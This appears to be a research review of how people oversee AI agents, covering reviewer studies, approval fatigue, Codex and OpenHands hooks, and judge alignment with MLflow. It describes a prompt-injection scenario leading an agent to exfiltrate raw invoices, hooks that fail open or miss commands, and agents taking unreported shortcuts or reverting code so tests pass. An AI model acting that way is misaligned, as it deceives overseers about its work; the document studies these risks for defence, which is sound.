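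*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which agents helped prove that xv6, a small operating system, works correctly. The team found it infeasible to review all the agents' internal assumptions, especially when one agent coordinated many others, and a bad assumption could keep the agents from finishing a proof for no obvious reason. So the team would ask a fresh agent to explain the project's state, problems and plan. This partial remedy needs no special software, and it often exposed the assumption that was holding up the work.

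In one case, an agent that had to decide whether the project was finished reported that it wasn't, because nobody had completed the proof that the file system would survive a crash. The agents had disclosed this in the design document, but it was in a long list of irrelevant details, and the team hadn't read that far.

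## Do people catch agents' mistakes when they review them?

A list of assumptions helps only if the person reading it notices the wrong ones, and reviewers often don't. In one controlled study, employees of a technology firm who had used agents before accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the original view and 11 of 24 with a redesigned view that set out the agent's assumptions.

That study is the last of three in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface that gives the user several chances to step in.

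### Shared planning and selective approval

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source web interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. A lead agent, the orchestrator, divides the work among specialised agents. A task goes like this:

1. If the orchestrator finds the request unclear, it asks the user a question.
2. It drafts a plan in plain language. The user can edit the steps, ask for another plan or accept this one, and the agents don't start on the plan until the user accepts it.
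3. While the agents work, the user can watch the browser and take control of it. The orchestrator's instructions are to ask the user for help only after the other agents have tried.
4. Before each action, an "action guard" decides whether the user has to approve it. Developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides.
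5. At the end, the user can check the answer against the record of the agents' actions or ask follow-up questions.

A shared plan can expose some assumptions early. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' examples, someone asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only the manufacturer sells the official charger can change that step. But many choices come up on web pages nobody had seen when the plan was made. The action guard is unlikely to catch mistakes in those choices, because an agent can pick the wrong price from a page just by reading it.

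Mozannar and colleagues ran benchmark tests of Magentic-UI in April and May 2025. On two sets of questions, it did about as well as Magentic-One, the autonomous system it is based on. It came close to the best published results on two sets of browsing tasks, but fell well short of them on GAIA, a test of general assistants. The tests ran without a user and approved every action automatically, so they measured the agent's ability, not the value of oversight. The team also tested the system with simulated users, real users and deliberate attacks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

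### What people missed with the ordinary log

In the first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use the standard Magentic-UI, with no second interface for comparison. The participants ran three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

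The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task, excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time. Most of the aquarium errors were assumptions. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

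The log was long and repetitive, and participants often trusted it over other evidence. One read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the browser showed two. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. But some participants knowingly let errors pass. One accepted five of the six recipes as "probably good enough".

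### How a reasonable process misleads

The next study tested three shorter ways to present a finished run. Twelve people took part, eight of them from the earlier study. They had to say whether the agent's answer was correct, and could also open the full log. The researchers made the summaries by hand:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main actions.
- **Citation:** a short explanation of the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots.
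- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Right verdict on wrong answers (%) | Right verdict on correct answers (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39 | 92 | 391 |
| Citation | 52 | 83 | 390 |
| Specification | 65 | 100 | 525 |

The specification did best but took more than two minutes longer than the others. Each summary had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

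People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." The flowchart encouraged this because it showed the order of the steps but not how well the agent had carried them out. In the aquarium example, a chart with the steps "find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits, compare with the passes" looks right whichever prices the agent used. Screenshots could also mislead, since some participants took the presence of evidence as a sign that the answer was correct.

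Half the participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One liked that it showed what other options there had been. But some felt lost without the order of events, and they went back to the full log more often with the specification than with either of the other summaries.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the log. The redesigned log marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and listed the agent's assumptions with short explanations. Each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. The researchers compared this version with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each version and had about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

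| Result | Ordinary log | Redesigned view |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper. The redesign led to two more right verdicts because people accepted correct answers they would otherwise have rejected. It did not help them catch more wrong answers.

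The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a correct one, and that doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the redesigned view, they were about equally sure whether the answer was right or wrong.

These results are tentative because there were only 12 participants. The 95 per cent interval for the time saved on catching errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes it.

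Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have helped raise participants' confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own log, so one appeared even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A safer design would base the ticks on an independent check or leave them out. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

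The study can't separate the effect of the assumptions from that of the ticks, links and highlights. Participants used the assumptions, and three disagreed with some and would have changed them. But one said the assumptions made sense and gave that as a reason to believe the results. Several said the list would be more useful in daily life than in the study. That is plausible, because the study's questions had fixed answers that didn't depend on anyone's circumstances or preferences. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand, and software that generates them would add its own mistakes.

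### Approval fatigue

Those participants spent about four minutes on each answer. Someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time may face hundreds of requests in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). The paper analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't given the user enough information (some reports fit both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script. Because the paper covers only reported problems, it doesn't show how often automatic approval leads to them.

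Other papers reach similar conclusions with less measurement. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed commercial agents and concluded that their reliance on repeated approval creates a high risk of fatigue, which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common approval prompt in real products, a raw command on a single line, gives the reviewer the least information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep work moving. Past approvals are therefore poor evidence that the user would agree with the next request.

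Better prompts help people refuse requests that break their instructions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each one of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

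| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Legitimate requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked and the consequence stated | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

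Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Also stating the consequence and linking the evidence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without these additions.

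These prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 of them would take almost two hours, compared with 54 minutes for the short descriptions. Informative prompts are therefore practical only if a framework shows far fewer of them. The experiment didn't test fatigue, since each session lasted about 20 minutes and half the requests should have been refused. In ordinary work nearly all requests are harmless, and Hossain and colleagues expect the main danger to become people approving requests out of habit.

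### A right answer from the wrong method

Experiments like these give reviewers a finished question with a known answer. Passi and Singh (2026) studied oversight in a workplace for *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They observed a computational biology lab that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks, and interviewed people who build, use and study agents. The field notes they cite date from October to December 2025.

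In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly was close to the group's average, so the result passed the lab's automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. A reviewer who checked only the number would have approved a method that could fail badly on the next set of flies.

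The same lab found an easy way to look for another kind of error. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a researcher plotted both legs' positions and checked that the lines alternated too. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot can still look normal, however, when a mistake has shifted every label by one video frame.

Passi and Singh conclude that a person can step in effectively only with enough knowledge of the system, a clear view of its work and real control over it. In their view, developers too often provide a pause button and neglect the rest. They recommend that developers

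- let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it;
- provide practical controls, with guidance on how to use them, before a run starts;
- choose what to show according to the task and the user's expertise.

Organisations that use agents should make sure they can get access to logs and an independent review after an incident. They should also give reviewers the time, training and authority to stop an agent, and have teams and the wider organisation share oversight with individual users. Otherwise, the person who clicked "approve" may take the blame for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

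The report's evidence comes from detailed cases at one lab, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. Unlike most users, the lab was also looking for agents' mistakes. The advice about authority and time is still sensible. The advice about clickable outputs needs more testing, because the redesigned view in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study had such links and people caught no more errors with it.

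### What a finding should contain

These studies suggest five things that a reviewer needs from each finding. The table applies them to the aquarium.

| Element | Example | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | The agent used prices for people from outside Washington State | Partly tested: two people found errors from a list of assumptions, but no study isolated its effect |
| The alternative | Prices for Washington residents | Plausible: participants liked seeing other options |
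| The evidence | The request doesn't mention where the family lives, and the agent left the residency box unticked | Tested: unsafe approvals fell from 55.0 to 32.5 per cent when reviewers got the exact action, instructions and log |
| The consequence | The saving would change, and the passes might no longer be worth buying | Tested with an uncertain result: a further fall to 24.2 per cent, combined with linked evidence |
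| An easy correction | A button that repeats the calculation with resident prices | Plausible: participants asked to change assumptions and to have more options than accept or reject |

Evidence is the best-supported element, but it may help reviewers less with implicit assumptions. Hossain and colleagues tested actions that broke an explicit instruction, so reviewers had a rule to compare them with. When reviewers check an implicit assumption, they have no such rule and must decide what they want.

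How agents respond to corrections has received too little attention. When the two participants in the opening study noticed the residency assumption and asked for resident prices, Magentic-UI failed to satisfy at least one of them. A reviewer who learns that corrections rarely work has little reason to keep looking for mistakes.

### Would a long list bring the fatigue back?

A tool that presents every assumption with all five elements could easily exhaust its users. Wu's rate implies about 100 findings for a 300-line change, which would take about an hour at 33 seconds each. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study felt overwhelmed by the requirements and assumptions for a single question, and one predicted that in practice they would check only some of them.

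Tools could rank their findings by consequence, so that a person sees the few that matter and can ignore the rest. One participant in the second study suggested ordering assumptions by importance. Magentic-UI's action guard does something similar for actions by checking whether the user could undo them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups actions by everyday effects, such as spending money, sending messages or deleting things. These groups could also help rank assumptions.

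For some tasks, a tool could measure an assumption's effect instead of guessing it. It could calculate the aquarium saving with both sets of prices and put the assumption at the top only if the answer changed enough to affect the decision. Repeating the task this way takes far more work for a login system than for a sum. When it takes too much, the tool has to rely on a model's estimate, like AssumptionMiner's untested severity ratings.

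Ranking an agent's choices by how much they affect the result would also have failed in the biology lab. Using all the flies would hardly have changed the number, so the agent's shortcut would have been at the bottom of the list, even though the scientists considered it unacceptable. A lab could fix this with a rule that puts any departure from its standard method at the top. Other fields would need their own rules, written by people who know the work.

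Ranking helps when the list is long, but it doesn't stop people from approving a short list out of habit. None of these studies tested whether reviewers stay alert when nearly everything they see is fine. A team could test this by occasionally planting an assumption it knows is wrong and counting how often the reviewer catches it.

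## Can review findings correct a running agent and improve later checks?

When a developer answers a finding about MD5 with "use bcrypt", the agent can act on the answer immediately, before more code depends on MD5. The scanner's developer can also save the answer as a labelled example to improve later scans. Open-source software exists for both purposes, though hardly any of it was designed for checking assumptions.

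### Ways to reach a working agent

A hook is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before or after a tool call. In Codex, a hook that runs before a call can refuse it with a reason, add a comment for the agent, or rewrite the call, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. A hook that runs after a call can't undo what the call did, but it can replace the tool's result with feedback. A hook that runs when the agent tries to finish can keep it working by giving a reason, which Codex treats as a new prompt from the user.

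A person or program can also send the agent a message during a run. In Codex, pressing Enter adds the message to the current turn, and pressing Tab saves it for the next one. *Plan Mode Mechanics* (Vaughan, 2026) gives "Use bcrypt instead of argon2" as an example of a message sent with Enter, a correction much like the one in the MD5 case. Docker's agent software gives other programs the same two options through separate addresses, as Docker's *api server* documents. A reviewer agent could therefore send its findings without anyone typing them.

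The simplest idea is a shared file that the reviewer writes and the agent rereads, which is how Webber planned to add live feedback to Spyder. The standing instruction file that many projects already have is unsuitable for this. Codex reads `AGENTS.md` once per run, which usually means once per launched session, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, so a finding added partway through would normally have no effect until the next session. A more reliable method is a hook that checks a findings file after each tool call and passes any new entries to the agent.

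| Harness | Before a tool call | After a tool call | When the agent tries to finish | Message during a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Refuse with a reason, comment or rewrite | Comment, or replace the result | Continue with the finding as a new prompt | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Refuse with a reason or rewrite | Comment, or replace the result | Reject the answer and retry | Experimental, off by default |
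| OpenHands | Refuse with a reason | Can't block | Refuse to finish | Yes, from a program |

Gemini CLI's *Hooks reference* and *Model steering (experimental)* and OpenHands' *Hooks* provide the details for the other two harnesses. Mistral's Vibe can also block or rewrite calls and force a retry, according to Mistral's *Hooks*. OpenHands follows the same rules for hooks as Claude Code, and Codex uses similar events, so developers can reuse much of a hook script across the three.

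In OpenHands' test *Send Message While Running*, a program sends a second message while the agent is busy. The first message asks for two lines in a file with a three-second wait between them, and the second asks for another line. The script reports success if the file contains the first two lines, even if the agent ignored the second message. A feedback-channel test based on this script would need to check for the third line too.

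### One finding, step by step

Here is how a developer could use Codex hooks to deal with the MD5 finding before the agent writes the file:

1. The developer submits the login prompt. A hook saves a copy of it.
2. The agent proposes an edit that creates auth.py. Codex holds the edit and passes it to a second hook.
3. The hook's script looks in a file of settled choices and finds nothing about password hashing. It sends the edit and the saved prompt to a reviewer model.
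4. The reviewer reports that the code uses MD5, that the prompt doesn't specify a hash function, and that bcrypt would also satisfy it.
5. The script returns the refusal below. Codex doesn't make the edit, and the agent receives the reason.
6. The agent asks the developer, who replies "bcrypt". The hook that saved the original prompt now saves this reply as a settled choice.
7. The agent proposes the edit again with bcrypt, and the script lets it through.

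```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "auth.py hashes passwords with MD5. The request names no hash function. bcrypt also fits and is far harder to crack. Ask the user which to use before writing this file."
  }
}
```

Without the file of settled choices, a developer who needed MD5, perhaps to match an old database, could approve it and the hook could still refuse it again. If the script instead rewrote the edit to use bcrypt without asking, it would replace the agent's unstated choice with its own.

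OpenAI's May 2026 documentation lists the "ask" decision in Codex's format as unsupported, though it looks ideal for step 5. If a hook returns "ask", Codex marks the hook as failed and goes ahead with the edit.

OpenHands and Gemini CLI also let an action through when a check crashes. In both, a hook blocks a call by exiting with code 2. A Python script that crashes normally exits with code 1, which both harnesses treat as a minor error, so the MD5 edit would go through. Auto-review instead refuses the action if its own review fails. A developer should crash the hook on purpose once to see what happens.

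Codex hooks also don't cover every tool. OpenAI warns that they miss some shell commands, and that the agent can often do the same work another way. Codex skips each new or changed hook until a user approves it. OpenAI says hooks are on by default, but Vaughan wrote in August that users have to switch them on, so it's worth checking the `/hooks` screen before relying on one.

OpenHands can run a reviewer agent as the hook, so the developer doesn't have to write a script that calls a model. The reviewer gets a description of the event, follows a written policy, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. It works in its own conversation, so a developer who wants it to check for assumptions should also give it the user's request. The sample policy ends with "When unsure, prefer allow", so it would let most assumptions through, as AlignmentCheck's instructions do.

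Strands Agents, an open-source framework, has an experimental handler that can let a tool call proceed, cancel it with guidance for the agent, or pause it for human input. This makes it more useful than a simple critic, which has no option to ask the user.

### When the finding arrives late

If an agent makes 60 edits and a review before each one takes 20 seconds, the run takes 20 minutes longer. Since version 0.148.0, released in August 2026, Codex has been able to run up to eight hooks at a time in the background instead. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* that a background hook can't block or change anything. Its output reaches the agent after the current model request or at the next user turn.

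Suppose a background hook reviews auth.py while the agent keeps working. Before the finding arrives, the agent writes a registration page that saves MD5 strings, creates some accounts, and writes tests that expect those strings. The agent then reads "use bcrypt, not MD5" and changes the line in auth.py. Nobody with an existing account can log in, because the new code can't check a password against an MD5 string. The agent can't convert the stored strings to bcrypt, because it can't recover the passwords from them. It has to recreate the accounts, or keep some MD5 code until each user next logs in. Several tests also fail, and a careless agent might make them pass by going back to MD5.

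When a finding comes late, the reviewer should therefore ask for more than a one-line change. The reviewer should tell the agent which edit introduced the choice, then have it list everything that now depends on that choice and propose a plan before changing anything. Outside feedback can still help at this stage. Correct verdicts helped in BOBA-Bench, though some repairs there broke other code.

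Messages to a running agent can arrive late too. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent, a steering message doesn't interrupt a tool call, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*. If the agent has already started a script that creates 10,000 accounts, the correction has to wait until that call ends. Gemini CLI's *Use Plan Mode with model steering for complex tasks* advises users to steer during the research phase, before the agent has drafted its plan.

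A sensible compromise is for the agent to wait only for reviews of choices that are hard to reverse, such as how to store passwords or which records to delete. Other reviews can run in the background, with a last check when the agent tries to finish. That check needs a limit, because a hook that keeps blocking the agent from finishing can keep it working indefinitely. Codex's input to the hook shows whether the hook has already sent the agent back once, and OpenHands' example stops after ten steps.

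### From verdicts to labelled examples

Improving the scanner takes longer, because it requires a collection of verdicts. Each verdict needs to answer two separate questions.

| Finding | Is this a real choice that the request left open? | Is the choice acceptable here? |
|---|---|---|
| The code hashes passwords with MD5 | Yes | No |
| Sessions live in memory | Yes | Yes, for a prototype |
| Tokens expire after an hour (in fact they never expire) | No | Not applicable |

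Answers to the first question help improve detection because they separate true findings from false ones. Answers to the second belong in the project's instructions. OpenAI's *Customization* advises developers to add a rule to `AGENTS.md` when they have given the same feedback more than once. A rule such as "use bcrypt for passwords" should keep the agent from choosing MD5 again, which is better than detecting the choice afterward. A tool with a single accept button can't record the two answers separately.

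MLflow, an open-source platform for recording and evaluating model runs, can revise a judge from human verdicts. A judge here is a model with written instructions for grading something. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* describes the process, which a developer could apply to findings like this:

1. Write a judge that reads the request and a finding, and answers whether the finding describes a real choice that the request left open.
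2. Run the judge on stored findings.
3. Have people answer the same question. MLflow pairs their answers with the judge's only if both have exactly the same name.
4. Run an optimiser, which compares the answers and revises the judge.
5. Compare the old and new judges on findings that the optimiser hasn't used.

MLflow recommends at least ten labelled logs, with at least 30 per cent positive and 30 per cent negative. Its quick-start example creates 15 and uses all of them for alignment, which leaves none for step 5. The sample test code counts any log without a human label as an error for both judges, so a developer should remove unlabelled logs first.

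The default optimiser, MemAlign, turns reviewers' comments into written guidelines and stores some of their verdicts as examples. For each new case, the judge gets all the guidelines and, by default, the five most relevant examples. Step 5 is therefore especially important, because if someone tests the judge on a case it learned from, MemAlign may retrieve that case along with the human answer.

MemAlign is experimental, but people can read what it has learned. MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* shows how to print the guidelines and remove anything learned from an outdated or mistaken verdict. It strongly recommends that reviewers explain their answers. An explanation such as "Not a real choice, because the settings file requires it" can become a useful guideline, but if the reviewer only says "no", the model has to infer the reason.

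MLflow's other two optimisers come from DSPy, an open-source library that adjusts prompts to improve a score the developer chooses. SIMBA repeatedly refines the judge's instructions. GEPA uses a model to analyse the judge's failures and propose better instructions, and MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer* recommends it for complex criteria with detailed written feedback. By default, GEPA can make up to four times as many evaluation calls as there are training examples, so 50 labelled findings would allow 200 calls.

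### How much do judges improve?

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports the clearest published figure, though from a small test. It used DSPy's simplest optimiser, which adds labelled examples to the prompt, with 20 labelled samples for training and 10 for evaluation. The judge's average agreement with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

People and the judge both gave scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 on several dimensions. If agreement means one minus the gap between the two scores, the improvement totals 0.6 points per dimension across the ten samples, or roughly one fewer half-point disagreement on each dimension. A different choice of ten samples could easily erase that improvement.

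MLflow's guide claims much larger gains but gives no sample size. It says that aligned judges make 30 to 50 per cent fewer false positives and negatives. Databricks' *Align judges with humans* instead claims a 30 to 50 per cent improvement in agreement with people. These can't both be relative gains for a judge that starts at 80 per cent agreement. Cutting its errors by 30 to 50 per cent would bring agreement to between 86 and 90 per cent, but raising agreement by even 30 per cent would bring it to 104 per cent, which is impossible.

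None of these figures is about implicit assumptions. Aligning a judge with human reviewers also can't make it better than those reviewers, and people who review agents' work miss a lot.

### How a tool learns to hide a risk

The main danger is that the system learns from reviewers' habits. In an invented example, a scanner reports 50 findings to a team that has a single accept button. Twenty are about login tokens that never expire. The team is building prototypes, so it accepts 19 of these and objects to one, which is in a service open to the public. Of the other 30 findings, it accepts 6 and objects to 24.

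Now an optimiser revises the scanner so that it reports what the team objects to and stays silent about what the team accepts. Compare two versions:

- **Report everything.** This matches the team on the 1 + 24 findings it objected to, or 25 of 50 (50 per cent).
- **Report everything except tokens that never expire.** This matches on 19 + 24 findings, or 43 of 50 (86 per cent).

The optimiser will rank the second version higher. The share of reported findings that the team objects to also rises, from 25 of 50 to 24 of 30, so the scanner looks more precise. But it no longer reports the risk in the public service, where anyone who steals a token can use it indefinitely.

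The mistake is also hard to catch, because the team can give verdicts only on findings it sees, and the scanner no longer reports token expiry. If the next five services are all public, the team will hear nothing about their tokens. Webber's Spyder, which learns from past verdicts, has this weakness.

Memory built by an agent's own hooks could cause a similar problem. Gemini CLI's guide to writing hooks includes an example that extracts project knowledge at the end of each session and adds it to later prompts. If an agent assumed that the service runs on one server, the hook could store that assumption as a fact about the project. Later agents would treat it as an instruction, and a scanner could justifiably mark it as confirmed.

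### Safeguards

The best protection is to keep detection separate from acceptance, as in the table of verdicts above. The scanner would keep finding tokens that never expire, and a separate filter would control whether they are shown. Each acceptance would become a rule in that filter, with a stated scope. If the scanner's prompt were changed instead, the scanner would stop producing the accepted findings, and nobody could check them.

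**Held-out labels.** Some labelled logs should be kept from the optimiser, and their labels must come from careful reviewers, not everyday clicks. In the example, held-out verdicts from the same team would reflect the same habit and favour the worse scanner. The held-out set should include rare, serious assumptions, and recall should be reported separately for each type. Inspect Scout can compare a scanner's results with these labels, but in Meridian Labs' guide the developer has to revise the scanner.

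**Random audits.** A reviewer should regularly see a random sample of what the filter has hidden. If a share *s* of the hidden findings is serious, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is about

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If one in 20 of the findings hidden by a filter is serious, a random sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one serious finding, and a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance. A team that can't read that many should sample more heavily from risky types, such as findings about passwords, payments and deletion. It could also prevent the filter from hiding those types.

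A rule that expires, such as "Accept tokens without an expiry in prototypes until 1 December, or until the service goes public", is much safer than a permanent one. MLflow's `unalign` function can remove lessons learned from verdicts that someone has marked as outdated, but its guide describes no automatic expiry. A developer could add a scheduled script that marks old verdicts. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who stress that people need to stay involved as their expectations change.

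### Joining the parts

Most of the components for both kinds of feedback have been released. Hooks can deliver a finding in time to stop an edit, Scout can search the logs, and MLflow can collect verdicts and revise a judge. Scout can also read logs recorded by MLflow. As of early October 2026, though, no released tool seems to combine these parts to surface assumptions. Webber's private Spyder comes closest in design, but he had not built its live feedback when he described it.

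A developer who wants to connect them would have to write a fair amount of code: a hook that reviews edits against the original request, a shared record of findings and verdicts, a filter with scoped and expiring rules, and a routine that picks hidden findings for audit. The record is the hardest part because each tool identifies findings differently. The hook uses the session and tool call, Scout uses a message in a log, and MLflow uses a trace and the name of a judge. If the developer later moves the MD5 line to another file, the record also has to link it to the earlier choice, or the team will have to answer the same question again.
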